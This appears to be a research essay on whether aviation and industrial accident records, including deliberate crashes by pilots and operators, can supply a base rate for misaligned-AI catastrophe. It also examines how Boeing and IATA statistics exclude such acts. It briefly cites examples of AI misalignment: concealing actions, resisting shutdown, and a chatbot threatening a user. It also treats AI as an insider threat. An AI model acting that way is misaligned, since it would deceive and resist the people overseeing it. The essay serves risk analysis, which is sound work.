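# What deliberate operator acts in accident records imply for estimates of misaligned AI

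## Accident frequencies as a starting estimate for AI catastrophe

An accident prior is an estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe based on how often earlier technologies, such as aircraft, reactors and chemical plants, have caused disasters. Some people use it as a first guess because no AI catastrophe has happened yet, so there are none to count. But people trusted to run the machinery caused some of the recorded disasters on purpose, and opinions differ on what those cases imply for AI.

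Misaligned AI systems are those that act on aims their developers and users did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives examples of what misalignment could lead to, such as supplying false information, concealing undesirable actions and resisting shutdown. It also describes a mild real case, in which an early version of a leading chatbot told a user it could blackmail, threaten and hack them. Nobody had intended this output, and the report leaves open whether such episodes foreshadow anything worse. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith defines misaligned behaviour more narrowly, as unintended behaviour that results from problems with a system's objectives. Under this definition, a program that hides its mistakes in order to score well is misaligned, while one that misreads an X-ray because the image is blurred has failed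 without being misaligned.

### Base rates, priors and reference classes

A base rate is how often a kind of event has happened per unit of exposure, such as crashes per million flights. The past cases used to calculate it are its reference class. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the example of an insurer estimating how likely a driver is to crash. The insurer can start with all drivers in the same city, then narrow the class by age or type of car. A base rate is often the most sensible prior available, a prior being the probability a person assigns to something before considering evidence specific to the case.

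Suppose a plant runs 1,000 pumps of one type, and 10 of them fail in a typical year. Before anyone inspects a particular pump, 1% is a reasonable prior that it will fail this year. Each pump has a vibration alarm that goes off in 90% of pumps that are about to fail and in 5% of healthy ones. That makes about 9 alarms from failing pumps and about 50 from healthy ones, so a pump whose alarm is ringing has a 9 in 59 chance of failing, or about 15%. If an engineer had instead used a newer model of pump as the reference class, and one in a thousand of those fails each year, the same alarm would have raised the probability to just under 2%.

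We have no alarm for AI with a known error rate. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a workshop on the subject, describes most work on catastrophic AI risk as still primarily qualitative and notes that there is little empirical precedent. When the specific evidence is this hard to quantify, the final estimate tends to stay near the starting estimate, so the choice of reference class matters a great deal.

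The case for starting from a base rate anyway rests on forecasters' experience in other fields. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), the economist Zach Freitas-Groff, who assembled dozens of reference classes for AI risk, cites research on judgement in which forecasts based on past cases usually beat those based on the details of the case at hand. The best forecasters typically begin with a base rate and then adjust it. He recommends his own figures as a starting point and warns against treating them as final.

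### Steinhardt's count of historical catastrophes

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, made one of the more careful attempts to build such a starting point in *Analyzing the historical rate of catastrophes* (2023). He combined Wikipedia's lists of major wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters, and slavery and other forced labour, then divided each death toll by the world population at the start of the event. He counted an event as a catastrophe if it killed at least 0.1% of humanity, and as a "strict" catastrophe if it killed at least 1% and lasted less than a decade.

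| Type of event | Catastrophes | Strict catastrophes |
|---|---|---|
| Wars | 33 | 5 |
| Famines | 28 | 8 |
| Epidemics | 15 | 4 |
| Forced labour | 6 | 0 |
| Natural disasters | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 85 | 17 |

Eleven of the strict catastrophes happened after 1500, which gives a base rate of about 2% a year. Steinhardt found that among events that kill at least 1% of humanity, those ten times as deadly are about a tenth as common. The base rate for an event that kills 10% of humanity is therefore about 0.2% a year, or about 5% over 25 years.

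He describes these numbers as rough. The count for every kind of event, including famines, jumps in the 1500s and again in the 1900s, and he attributes much of this to better record-keeping. Many events also had several causes. There has been a lull since about 1960. The list includes nine famines from the first half of the twentieth century and one from the second. A forecaster who used the last sixty years as the reference class would get a lower figure than one who used the last five hundred.

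Steinhardt considered technological disasters as a possible further source but left them out because their death tolls were so much smaller than those of the other five kinds. He concludes that "the mere presence of technology cannot move us far above the base rate", since people have developed many technologies and none has caused a catastrophe by his definition. The core of the accident prior is that, if AI is one more powerful technology, the long record of powerful technologies that did not kill a thousandth of humanity is a reason to expect that AI won't either.

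The sentence's value as evidence depends on the counting rule, the definition that decides which events enter a statistic. With about eight billion people alive, 0.1% is eight million deaths. No air crash, reactor accident or chemical release has killed close to that many people, whether it was caused by mistake or on purpose. A count with a threshold that high cannot distinguish a technology that never fails from one that fails every year and kills hundreds each time.

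Steinhardt sorts the causes of past catastrophes into three groups: natural events on a regional or global scale, well-adapted organisms that copy themselves, and coordinated groups of people seeking resources, land or power. He argues that AI shares features with the last two, because it can copy itself, developers can train it to coordinate, and it may seek power. The clean record of other technologies lowers his prior for AI, but he still expects AI to add 10 percentage points to the 5% chance, over 25 years, of a catastrophe with a 10% death rate. The extra 10 points are his personal judgement, not a result of the count, and he left their justification to a later post.

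Wars and forced labour make up 39 of the 85 catastrophes in his table, so the historical record of mass death includes much harm that somebody intended, or at least pursued for some purpose. But these were the aims of states and armies, and people operating a particular machine do not appear as a cause at this scale.

### From no catastrophes to a probability

A count of zero does not mean a probability of zero, and forecasters need some rule for turning one into the other. Freitas-Groff lists past inventions that an observer at the time might reasonably have feared would wipe out humanity. He then applies a standard statistical device, the Jeffreys prior, which starts at an average of 50% and moves with each observation. After *n* threatening inventions and no extinction, the chance of extinction from the next one is

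1 / (2*n* + 2).

Nine such inventions give 1 in 20, or 5%. His results for the 50 years after a threatening invention range from about 0.6% to 6%, depending on how he groups and counts the inventions. He regards them as upper bounds because the calculation leaves out all other evidence, such as humans' survival for hundreds of thousands of years.

The same record is compatible with much higher risks. If each of nine inventions had carried a 40% chance of extinction, there would still have been about a 1% chance that none would have caused it. That would have been very lucky, but the possibility shows that nine cases without extinction constrain the risk estimate only loosely. In practice, the estimate depends mostly on the prior and on which inventions are counted.

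The estimate also depends on the unit of exposure. *A toy model for technological existential risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats each year of technological discovery as one draw from an urn that might contain a fatal invention. If the draws began with agriculture some 10,000 years ago, our survival so far implies about a 1% chance of extinction in the next century. If nearly all the important discoveries belong to the last 250 years, the chance is 28%. Steinhardt similarly questions whether years are the right unit for his own work, and asks whether to count doublings of the world economy instead.

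Narayanan and Kapoor think AI extinction has no usable reference class. They reject accidents that cause mass deaths as a candidate because such accidents provide no evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They accept that past disasters can offer qualitative lessons, but object to using them to estimate probabilities. Published estimates differ by a factor of a hundred or more, even among experts, which gives their objection some support. Still, a person who declines to use any reference class needs some other starting point, and readers can criticise a stated starting point more easily than an unstated one, even if the stated one is bad.

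### The objection from aims, and a reply

A more specific objection to the accident prior is that, even if reference classes are sound in general, this one leaves out the thing people fear. Carlsmith writes that the damage from a plane crash or a reactor meltdown is passive. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread or to outwit the people containing it. An AI system that seeks power would work against their efforts. Even pathogens and computer viruses, which copy themselves, lack the kind of agency and intelligence he has in mind. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) similarly contrasts AI with other technologies, which do not actively resist attempts to limit their effects.

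The historian Yuval Noah Harari told Jiménez Barca (2026), in the El País interview *Yuval Noah Harari*, that a knife does not choose between murder and salad, and nuclear energy does not choose between destroying a city and lighting it, but an agent makes decisions. Freitas-Groff uses known threats of human extinction as one reference class for priors of this kind, but he concedes that advanced AI is likely to be more damaging than accidental risks because it would be an agent.

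If the objection is right, the good safety record of past technologies is weak evidence about the safety of technologies that have aims, because past technologies had none.

An obvious reply to Carlsmith's contrast is that people run these machines. An aircraft has pilots and a reactor has a control-room crew, and these people have aims, plans and sometimes grievances. A few have used their position to cause a disaster deliberately, as the co-pilot of a Germanwings airliner did in 2015. A deliberate operator event is a disaster or near-disaster that a person trusted to run the system caused on purpose. If the accident records contain such events, a frequency drawn from them already partly covers the case in which an agent inside the system turns against it. Carlsmith's contrast would then hold only for the aircraft without its crew.

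Set out in full, the reply needs three premises:

1. Accident records already include failures driven by an agent's aims.
2. The harm in those cases shows roughly how bad such failures get.
3. AI agents resemble those operators closely enough for the figures to transfer.

All three together would support using an accident prior with no extra allowance for misaligned AI. Any one of them can fail on its own, and the consequences depend on which one does.

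Premise 1 is about frequency. If a technology has ten disasters per million hours of operation and operators caused two of them on purpose, statistics that omit those two would give a rate of eight and make the share of deliberate disasters appear to be zero instead of a fifth. So if the premise fails, the estimate is too low, but how much too low depends on the size of the disasters. Adding back two events that killed a few hundred people each would raise the disaster rate by a quarter, but Steinhardt's count of technological catastrophes would still be zero.

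Premise 2 brings in severity, which depends largely on reach, or how much harm an agent can do from its position once it has decided to act. A pilot can destroy one aircraft and whatever it hits. If recorded death tolls reflect that limit on a single person's position, they don't limit how much harm an agent with access to more could do, and the estimate should rise. But the records may also omit deliberate acts that a colleague stopped in time. The average recorded harm would then overstate the harm from a typical attempt, and correcting for this would lower the estimate.

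A respectable argument from analogy supports premise 3. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) groups AI models with human insiders, people with authorised access who use it against the organisation or the public, because both may pursue goals the organisation did not intend. It also describes behaviours in AI models that could greatly increase the harm by widening a model's access or helping it avoid detection. Such differences from human insiders would raise the estimate, as would a flaw shared by thousands of copies of one model or an ability to keep pursuing an aim after a first attempt fails. Other differences would lower it, for instance if AI systems lacked the despair or resentment behind some human acts, or if developers could test and watch a model far more closely than an airline can watch a pilot.

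Narayanan and Kapoor's position amounts to rejecting premise 3 for every past case, including pilots. If they are right, no figure from past cases transfers to AI, so there is no estimate to correct up or down.

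## Deliberate harm, rule-breaking and error by human operators

Whether accident records already include failures driven by an agent's aims depends on which failures we count. Operators have aims in nearly everything they do at work. Both a technician who skips an inspection to get home early and a pilot who deliberately flies into a mountain are acting on an aim. If both counted, a large share of all accidents would qualify, and the premise that the records include such failures would be true but of little use to anyone worried about an AI system working against the people in charge of it.

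Three questions about the operator narrow it down:

1. Did the operator mean to do the act?
2. Did the operator know that the act broke a rule?
3. Did the operator intend the harm?

A deliberate operator event needs a yes to all three, and the act has to be what brought about the disaster or near-disaster.

### Slips, lapses, mistakes, violations and sabotage

The questions follow a classification of unsafe acts by the British psychologist James Reason. He first divided errors into three kinds. In a slip, a person means to do one thing and does another. In a lapse, the person forgets. In a mistake, the action goes as planned but the plan is wrong. The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 led him to add a category, violations, because the reactor crew had knowingly departed from procedure to finish a test. He treated sabotage as the extreme form of violation, in which the person also intends the damage.

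| Type of act | Meant the act? | Knew it broke a rule? | Intended the harm? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | No | No | No | Reaching for the flap lever and moving the landing-gear lever |
| Lapse | No | No | No | Forgetting an item on a checklist |
| Mistake | Yes | No | No | Shutting down a healthy engine in the belief that it is the one on fire |
| Violation | Yes | Yes | No | Switching off an alarm to finish a job on time |
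| Sabotage | Yes | Yes | Yes | Flying a sound aircraft into the ground |

The word "violation" is clearer when used only for cases in which nobody wanted the harm. This distinction also matters for AI systems, which may break a rule just to finish a task.

The physical act rarely shows whether a case was deliberate harm, rule-breaking or error. Pilots cut off the fuel to their engines after every landing, and sometimes in flight because an engine is on fire. *Fuel Switches in the Cutoff Position on China Eastern flight 5735*, a post on the aviation-safety blog Fear of Landing, lists four recent accidents in which a pilot cutting off fuel seems to have played a part. Two were clearly inadvertent, according to the blog, and the other two remain unproven.

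Under this definition, a pilot who wants only to die but knows that his passengers will die with him counts as intending the harm, because their deaths are a certain result of his plan. Mental illness does not change this. A court might find a very ill person not responsible, but a frequency estimate depends on whether he intended the harm, not on whether he should be punished. Hijackers fall outside the definition, even when their intent is clear, because nobody trusted them to fly the plane.

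### Germanwings 9525 and China Eastern 5735

On 24 March 2015 the co-pilot of a Germanwings Airbus A320 travelling from Barcelona to Düsseldorf flew it into the French Alps, killing all 150 people aboard, including himself. *Final Report* (2016), by the French air accident investigation bureau (BEA), reconstructs the flight almost second by second. The captain left the cockpit at cruising height, and within half a minute the co-pilot had changed the autopilot's target altitude from 38,000 feet to 100 feet, the lowest an A320 accepts. During the ten-minute descent he raised the target speed to the maximum, kept the door locked and answered no calls from civil or military controllers. Someone asked for the door to be opened, and the recorder picked up what sounded like violent blows against it. The door, designed to resist intruders because of security rules, kept the crew out.

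On the outbound flight that morning, while the captain was also out of the cockpit, the altitude selector had been set to 100 feet for a few seconds and then changed back.

The evidence of intent is about as clear as it gets in such cases, because the co-pilot kept adjusting the speed during the descent, which neither a momentary slip nor unconsciousness would explain. BEA concluded that he had waited until he was alone and then intentionally set the descent. It gave much more space to how he came to be flying. He had suffered a severe depressive episode in 2008 and 2009, and his medical certificate carried a waiver that a relapse would have cancelled. From December 2014 he had new symptoms and saw several doctors. Two weeks before the crash, one of them diagnosed a possible psychosis and recommended hospital treatment. None of them told the aviation authorities, and not all of his sick notes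 reached the airline. BEA thought he probably feared losing his licence, and pointed to his lack of insurance against the lost income and to unclear German rules on medical confidentiality.

BEA's evidence on Germanwings 9525 shows that the co-pilot worked steadily towards a crash for ten minutes. It can't show what he believed he was doing, and his psychotic symptoms make his intent harder to judge. But estimating how often operators use a machine against the people aboard doesn't require knowing what he believed, so the flight belongs in the count.

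China Eastern 5735 is a harder case, because there is good evidence about the act but none about the person who did it. The Boeing 737 fell from cruise into a hillside in Guangxi, southern China, on 21 March 2022, killing all 132 people aboard. China led the investigation, and the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) helped to recover data from the damaged recorders. The NTSB's 2022 account of that work became public only in spring 2026, after a Chinese citizen requested it under the US freedom of information law. According to Fear of Landing, the fuel switches of both engines moved from run to cutoff at 29,000 feet, and the engines ran down. The plotted data also show both control columns pushed forward for a sustained period while the control wheels swung from side to side.

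The flight data end at about 26,000 feet because the flight data recorder had no battery and the generators stopped when the engines did. The voice recorder had a battery, and the NTSB recovered all four of its audio channels in excellent quality. The NTSB gave the audio to the Chinese authorities and kept no copy.

Neil Campbell, a former investigator at Australia's transport safety bureau, said the switch movements looked deliberate, according to Insurance Journal's *Fatal 2022 China Plane Crash Points to Midflight Fuel Cutoff* (2026). Experts who spoke to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also saw signs of a struggle for control. Chen and Broderick's *NTSB Documents Shed Light On China Eastern Crash* reports that the NTSB's analysis identified no technical fault that would explain the crash, but the NTSB did not name a probable cause.

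China had published no final report by early December 2026. Its aviation regulator called the accident very complicated and extremely rare in 2023, and a year later announced that it had found nothing wrong with the crew's qualifications, the radio communications or the weather. It issued no statement on the next two anniversaries. When a citizen asked for a progress report in 2025, the regulator refused, citing national security and social stability.

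The recorder data make an intentional act likely, because it is hard to think of an emergency that would lead a crew to stop both engines in cruise and push the nose down without contacting controllers. The data don't identify who was responsible, and nobody outside the investigation knows what each of the three pilots in the cockpit did. A count that required an official finding would leave the crash out.

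### EgyptAir 990, MH370 and Air India 171

The two official findings on EgyptAir 990 contradict each other. The Boeing 767 left New York for Cairo on 31 October 1999 and crashed into the Atlantic half an hour later, killing 217 people. Egypt had the right to investigate because the aircraft was registered there, and it delegated the investigation to the NTSB.

*EgyptAir Flight 990, Boeing 767-366ER, SU-GAP, 60 Miles South of Nantucket, Massachusetts* (NTSB, 2002) sets out the American case. The relief first officer asked to take his turn at the controls much earlier than usual. When the captain went to the toilet, the relief first officer disconnected the autopilot by hand. The throttles then moved to idle more than twice as fast as the automatic system could have moved them, before the elevators, the surfaces on the tail that pitch the aircraft up or down, pushed the nose down. He quietly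 said "I rely on God" eleven times and showed no surprise. The captain came back asking what was happening and got no answer. Shortly after the captain began trying to raise the nose, the left and right elevators moved in opposite directions, which happens on a 767 when two pilots apply enough opposing force to the controls. The fuel levers went to cutoff. The captain asked whether his colleague had shut off the engines, and repeatedly told him to pull with him.

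The NTSB examined four possible failures of the elevator system in depth. None reproduced the recorded movements, and the crew could have recovered from any of them. The NTSB gave the relief first officer's control inputs as the probable cause, but said the reason for them "was not determined".

The Egyptian Civil Aviation Authority's *Report of Investigation of Accident* denies that he dived the aircraft deliberately. It points to sheared rivets and a sheared pin in the mechanism of the right elevator, and to elevator malfunctions on other 767s. It also raises the possibility that he was avoiding a collision with an unidentified object, and says that the United States withheld the radar data needed to test this. The Egyptian team complained that the Americans ignored its input and that it often learned the NTSB's views from the press. But it did not claim to have proved a mechanical cause.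 The aviation journalist Learmount quotes its position that a double failure of the actuators driving the elevator was "plausible" but unconfirmed. Learmount judged the two sides' conclusions completely at odds, except on the path the aircraft flew.

The American evidence on what moved the controls looks much stronger, because a broken elevator would not explain why the throttles were pulled back beforehand or why the fuel was turned off. The evidence on intent is less clear, and much of the public argument about it rested on one Arabic sentence. Translators first rendered it as "I place my fate in the hands of God", which sounds like a farewell, and later settled on "I rely on God". Egyptian officials explained that people commonly use the phrase to ask for help with an ordinary task. The NTSB relied more on the calm repetition of the phrase during a dive than on the words themselves. It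 still declined to reach a conclusion about intent, so listing EgyptAir 990 as a pilot suicide goes beyond the investigators' findings.

Investigators cannot say whether a deliberate act caused the loss of Malaysia Airlines flight 370. The Boeing 777 disappeared on 8 March 2014 between Kuala Lumpur and Beijing with 239 people aboard. Its transponder, which identifies an aircraft to radar, stopped working, and the aircraft turned back across the Malay Peninsula. It continued to exchange automatic signals with a satellite for hours, and analysts inferred from these that it had come down in the southern Indian Ocean. Some debris later drifted ashore, but the Malaysian investigators had neither the bulk of the wreckage nor the flight recorders when they issued their main report in 2018.

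The investigators thought somebody had probably made the turn by hand, but they did not rule out interference by a third party and could not determine the cause. Police had found points on the captain's home flight simulator that, when joined, led towards the southern Indian Ocean. This is suggestive, though some people consider it close to decisive. The investigators found no change in his behaviour beforehand that pointed to a plan, and without a voice recording nobody can say who was in the cockpit or what they wanted.

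The investigation into the crash of Air India 171 is still open. On 12 June 2025 the Boeing 787 took off from Ahmedabad for London and crashed into the buildings of a medical college, killing 241 of the 242 people aboard and 19 on the ground. James (2026), in *Air India 171 final report due in 2-3 weeks, court told*, summarises the preliminary findings of India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau. About three seconds after lift-off both fuel switches moved from run to cutoff, and both engines lost thrust. The bureau did not explain how or why the switches moved. Ryan (2026), in *Air India Final Report Expected To Be Delayed*, adds that they moved about a second apart. One pilot asked the other about the cutoff, and the other replied that he hadn't done it. The switches later went back to run, and one engine had begun to recover when the aircraft hit the ground.

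A mechanical fault was one possible explanation. In 2018 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had warned that the locks on such switches could disengage, and Air India had not done the voluntary inspections the FAA suggested. That explanation now looks less likely. In July 2026 a minister told the Indian parliament that investigators had so far found no defect in the locking mechanism, according to Xinhua's *Indian gov't says no defects found in fuel switch* (2026). The German news report *Indien* (2026) noted that an examination of the whole thrust control module was continuing at a Boeing facility. It also reported that unnamed American sources believed someone had moved the switches on purpose, and that the head of the FAA had ruled out accidental movement in July 2025.

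None of this is a finding. A sound lock makes it more likely that someone moved the switches by hand, but it doesn't rule out a slip. Pilots make the same two movements after every flight, and many slips are well-practised routines carried out at the wrong moment. According to James, the final report missed an October deadline, and on 18 November 2026 the government told India's Supreme Court that it was two to three weeks away. It had not appeared by early December. Until it does, the crash should be counted in a separate category.

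### Chernobyl and Bhopal

In accidents at industrial plants, many of the people involved usually survive and can give their own version of events. Rule-breaking then gets at least as much attention as intended harm.

On the night of 26 April 1986, the crew at Chernobyl's fourth reactor were running a safety test to see whether the turbine, still spinning after a loss of outside power, could supply electricity until the diesel generators started. The reactor's power fell far below the level planned for the test, possibly because of an operator's slip. The crew raised it part of the way by withdrawing control rods, went ahead with the test, and then pressed the emergency shutdown button. The reactor exploded seconds later. The crew's actions were all consistent with wanting to complete the test, and no serious account suggests that anyone wanted an explosion.

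At a meeting in Vienna that August, Soviet experts presented the disaster as mainly the result of operators breaking rules. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the International Atomic Energy Agency, largely accepted this account in its 1986 report, INSAG-1. By 1992 the group had more information, some of it from Soviet specialists who disagreed with the original account, and its revised report, INSAG-7, gave much more weight to the reactor's design. The control rods had graphite sections at their lower ends, so fully withdrawn rods briefly increased the reaction when they re-entered the core, instead of damping it. Soviet engineers had noticed the effect at another plant in 1983, but the Chernobyl crew had received no adequate warning.

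INSAG-7 also withdrew some of the alleged violations. The operating instructions had not banned running the reactor for long at such low power, and they had allowed the crew to block the automatic shutdown linked to the turbines. INSAG-7 still found one serious breach, which was that the crew had left too few control rods in the core. But the instructions did not make clear that the shutdown system depended on the number of rods, and the instrument that calculated this number was some distance from the control desk. The advisory group still considered the operators' conduct an important part of the cause.

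The crew's acts looked like a series of violations in 1986, but within six years they turned out to include some permitted actions, some mistakes and at least one real violation whose danger the crew didn't understand. In *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, Reason (1990) argued that several disasters of the period began with human failures long before anyone could recognise an emergency, and that each cause was necessary but none was sufficient. He warned that the errors and violations of front-line staff still feature prominently in investigations.

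Bhopal raises the question of how much harm a saboteur must intend for an accident to count as deliberate harm. In December 1984, water got into a tank of methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic chemical used to make pesticides, at a plant in central India run by a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide. The reaction released about 40 tonnes of gas over the city and killed thousands of people. Union Carbide has long maintained that a disgruntled worker connected a water hose to the tank. The main support for this claim is a 1988 paper by Ashok Kalelkar of Arthur D. Little, a consultancy the company had hired. Kalelkar argued that closed valves and dry pipes ruled out the other likely route for the water, and cited a witness who found a pressure gauge missing from the tank and a hose beside it the next morning.

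Former workers and Indian investigators have favoured that other route. They say staff were washing out pipes without first inserting a metal plate to seal off the tank, and the water reached it through leaking valves. Both sides agree that the tank's refrigeration was off and that the flare tower, which should have burned escaping gas, was out of service. Indian courts have never convicted anyone of sabotage, but in 2010 one convicted former executives of the Indian subsidiary of causing death by negligence.

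Kalelkar's evidence is worth considering, but it came from a party with an enormous financial interest in the answer, and no independent body has confirmed it. Union Carbide's own account is that the worker wanted to spoil a batch of the chemical. If that is right, his act would be sabotage in Reason's sense, since he intended some damage, but he would not have intended to poison a city. Bhopal would then be better described as petty sabotage at a plant whose defences were down than as a deliberate operator event.

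### Why investigators struggle to establish intent

In most of the aviation cases, the only person who knew whether the act was deliberate died in the crash. Investigators have to infer a state of mind from recorded switch positions and cockpit sounds. This is much easier when the act lasts longer. The Germanwings co-pilot had ten minutes in which to change course and didn't, while the Air India switches were in cutoff for only seconds. Video would also help, because it would at least show who moved the controls, even if it didn't show why. The NTSB asked the FAA in 2000 to require cameras in cockpits, and later named EgyptAir 990 among the investigations that might have benefited. In 2002 it still rated the FAA's response as unacceptable.

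An interrupted act can be even harder to classify. In 2012 the first officer of JetBlue flight 191 locked out a captain who was having a mental breakdown, and passengers held the captain down until the aircraft landed. Because the first officer acted early, nobody can know whether the captain would have crashed the plane, or whether he had any settled intention.

Safety investigators also have limited reasons to pursue the question. Their job is to prevent future crashes, and BEA states explicitly that it does not apportion blame. When its investigators realised that someone had probably interfered with the Germanwings flight unlawfully, European rules required them to pass the relevant evidence to the judicial authorities at once. The rules also allowed BEA to continue its own inquiry, and it chose to. If it had stopped, the best account of the case might now be in a prosecutor's file, where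 people who compile accident statistics seldom look.

The parties also have a stake in the finding. A deliberate crash by the pilot largely clears the manufacturer of blame and leaves the airline to explain why it employed him. A broken part has the opposite effect. Egypt was defending the reputation of a state-owned airline against a finding from the country where Boeing builds its aircraft, and each side could suspect the other's motives. Employees can also apply pressure. The Week's *One year of Air India tragedy* (2026) mentions union opposition, and in *Final report on Ahmedabad plane crash will be ready*, Lalitha (2026) quotes a source who attributes the delay to heavy criticism of the preliminary report.

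In the industrial disasters, the organisations with most to lose favoured explanations that blamed the staff. Soviet officials could defend a reactor design by blaming the crew, and Union Carbide could defend its safety management by blaming a saboteur. A count based on interested parties' accounts would therefore tend to undercount deliberate acts by airline pilots and overcount those at industrial plants.

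The five flights discussed here killed 998 people. A counting rule that requires an official finding of intent includes only Germanwings, with 150 deaths. A rule that accepts any flight on which serious observers suspect a deliberate act could include all five. Neither figure is a good estimate, and these flights are not a random sample, because people discuss them because of that suspicion. But a researcher who chose between the two rules without saying so would change the number of events by a factor of five and the number of deaths by a factor of more than six.

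Collecting more cases of the same kind wouldn't necessarily solve this problem. EgyptAir, Malaysia Airlines and China Eastern were all under state control at the time of their crashes, and none of the three crashes has produced an official finding of intent. A French agency investigated the German airline's crash and did find intent. This pattern rests on very few cases, and the NTSB also stopped short of a finding on intent in the EgyptAir crash, though it had no Egyptian airline to protect. If the pattern holds more widely, however, the missing findings will cluster in particular countries and airlines, and a count of confirmed cases will be too low however many years it covers.

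## Whether accident statistics include deliberate acts

A forecaster who wants a base rate for air disasters will probably take it from Boeing, which has published a yearly accident summary since 1969. The summary covers large commercial jets except those built in China or the former Soviet Union. According to the latest edition, *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026), these jets had 645 fatal accidents in 998 million departures between 1959 and 2025, or about one for every 1.5 million flights. The definitions near the back of the summary determine whether that figure includes crashes that pilots caused on purpose.

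### Boeing's exclusions

Most of the exclusions are unremarkable, such as deaths from natural causes, stowaways and experimental test flights. Three others affect deliberate acts. Boeing leaves out:

- events that result from hostile action, including sabotage, hijacking, terrorism and military action
- injuries that people inflict on themselves or on others
- events in the category "missing, unknown or undetermined", until the official investigation determines otherwise.

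Boeing's 2005 edition already had the hostile-action rule, and named suicide as a further exclusion. But it also had a section on hostile acts at the back, with charts of the number of events, the deaths and the rate per million departures from 1983 to 2004. Boeing warned that the listing might be incomplete, but a reader could have used it to add the hostile acts back in, roughly. The 2026 edition has no such charts.

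Boeing's current rules don't mention suicide. A pilot who deliberately flies his passengers into a mountain inflicts injuries on himself and others, and his act could also be called sabotage, so at least one of the exclusions probably applies. The crashes Boeing lists are the best guide to how it reads its own rules.

The exclusion of undetermined events is more recent. The edition covering 2018 still had a category for them in its chart of fatal accidents, but the one covering 2022 left them out. Boeing says this matches the industry's efforts to identify and reduce the most dangerous types of accident. That is a reasonable aim, since nobody can fix an unknown fault. But together with the rule on hostile action, the exclusion means that a crash suspected to be deliberate enters the statistics only if investigators conclude that nobody intended it. If they confirm that the pilot crashed deliberately,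 it is left out as a hostile act, and if they can't decide or their government never publishes a finding, it is left out as undetermined.

The clearest current example is Air India 171, the deadliest airliner crash of 2025, which is missing from the main table in Boeing's 2026 edition. According to a note in that edition, the crash did not qualify because a study group at the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, had put it in the undetermined category. For 2025, the table lists 36 accidents with 67 deaths on board, 64 of them in a collision with an army helicopter near Washington. Air India's 241 deaths on board would have raised the total to 308.

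Crashes left out of accident statistics can be added later. EgyptAir 804 fell into the Mediterranean in 2016 with 66 people aboard, and Egyptian officials at first reported traces of explosives. ICAO's study group recently moved the crash from the undetermined category to fire, and Boeing now includes it in its accident statistics, about ten years after it happened.

### Which suspected pilot acts Boeing counts

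The 2016 edition of Boeing's accident summary omits both Germanwings 9525 and Metrojet 9268, the Russian airliner that a bomb destroyed over the Sinai in October 2015, killing 224 people. It lists 28 accidents for 2015, none with deaths on board. Both aircraft belonged to the Airbus A320 family, which the summary covers, so only its rule excluding hostile action explains their absence.

Other writers repeated the resulting figures. *On-Board Fatalities Plummet* (Werfelman, 2016) reported that deaths aboard Western-built commercial jets had fallen from 278 to zero, and stated in a note at the end that the figures excluded sabotage and terrorism. *A look at aviation accident statistics*, an article in an aviation-safety magazine, stated its exclusions more prominently, including suicide, and then called 2015 the safest year ever by number of fatal accidents, with only one. Two deliberate acts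 killed 374 people on jets that year, but someone who remembered just the headlines would think that almost nobody had died on one.

Boeing's accident statistics first excluded MH370, then apparently included it, then excluded it again. It was first excluded because Boeing counted missing aircraft only once the official search had ended. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, which publishes digests of these figures, Boeing's summary for 2014 left the flight out because it did not meet the company's definition of an accident. Boeing's 2017 edition explained that the search had been suspended but not officially terminated.

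Boeing seems to have added MH370 in *Statistical Summary 2018* (2019). Between the 2017 and 2019 editions, total deaths on board since 1959 rose by 546, from 29,784 to 30,330. Boeing's figures for 2018 account for 303 of these, and its figures for 2017, as reported by the Flight Safety Foundation, account for another four. The remaining 239 match the number of people aboard MH370. Between the same editions, the Boeing 777's fatal hull losses also rose from two to three, counting aircraft destroyed or never repaired in accidents that killed someone.

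By Boeing's 2023 edition, the 777's count was back to two, and the total since 1959 had dropped to 30,118 despite four more years of flying. Boeing warns that its periodic audits of the whole history can change its totals. The likely reason in this case is that Boeing had begun excluding undetermined events, and MH370's investigators had found no cause. The same table in the 2026 edition still gives two.

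The 2023 edition also reports no deaths on board for 2022, the year in which China Eastern 5735 crashed and killed 132 people. No note explains the omission. The crash was still missing in April 2026. For the whole decade from 2016 to 2025, the 2026 edition attributes 68 deaths on board to accidents in cruise and 71 to accidents in descent. The aircraft fell from cruise, and both figures are too low to include the 132 people on it.

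EgyptAir 990 is probably excluded as well. The 2016 edition lists two fatal hull losses for the Boeing 767 through 2015. Not counting hijackings, three 767s had crashed with deaths on board by then: a Lauda Air flight in 1991 because of a faulty thrust reverser, EgyptAir 990 in 1999, and an Air China flight in 2002 because of a badly flown approach. Of these, a hostile-action rule would remove only EgyptAir 990. If that is right, Boeing applied the rule to a crash for which the NTSB had declined to give a motive.

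Boeing appears to have removed both Germanwings, a proven deliberate crash, and the four unresolved flights from the current edition of its accident statistics. A forecaster who uses Boeing's rate therefore can't argue that it already covers pilots who crash deliberately.

### How IATA, ICAO and the NTSB count

The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, publishes the other widely quoted set of figures, which include smaller aircraft that Boeing leaves out, among them many propeller planes. In the appendices to its 2025 safety report, IATA classes crashes caused by deliberate violence as "non-operational" because it considers violence a matter of security rather than flight safety. Training and test flights are in the same category because they carry special risks.

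IATA counted 136 deaths for 2015. It excluded nearly three times as many, the 374 people killed aboard Germanwings 9525 and Metrojet 9268, because it attributed those deaths to unlawful interference. The NZ Herald (2016) noted the exclusion before giving IATA's rate for jets of one major accident per 3.1 million flights. Only the 150 Germanwings deaths resulted from a deliberate act by an operator, the co-pilot. The Metrojet deaths were caused by a bomber, so adding back all 374 would overstate the deaths from deliberate operator acts.

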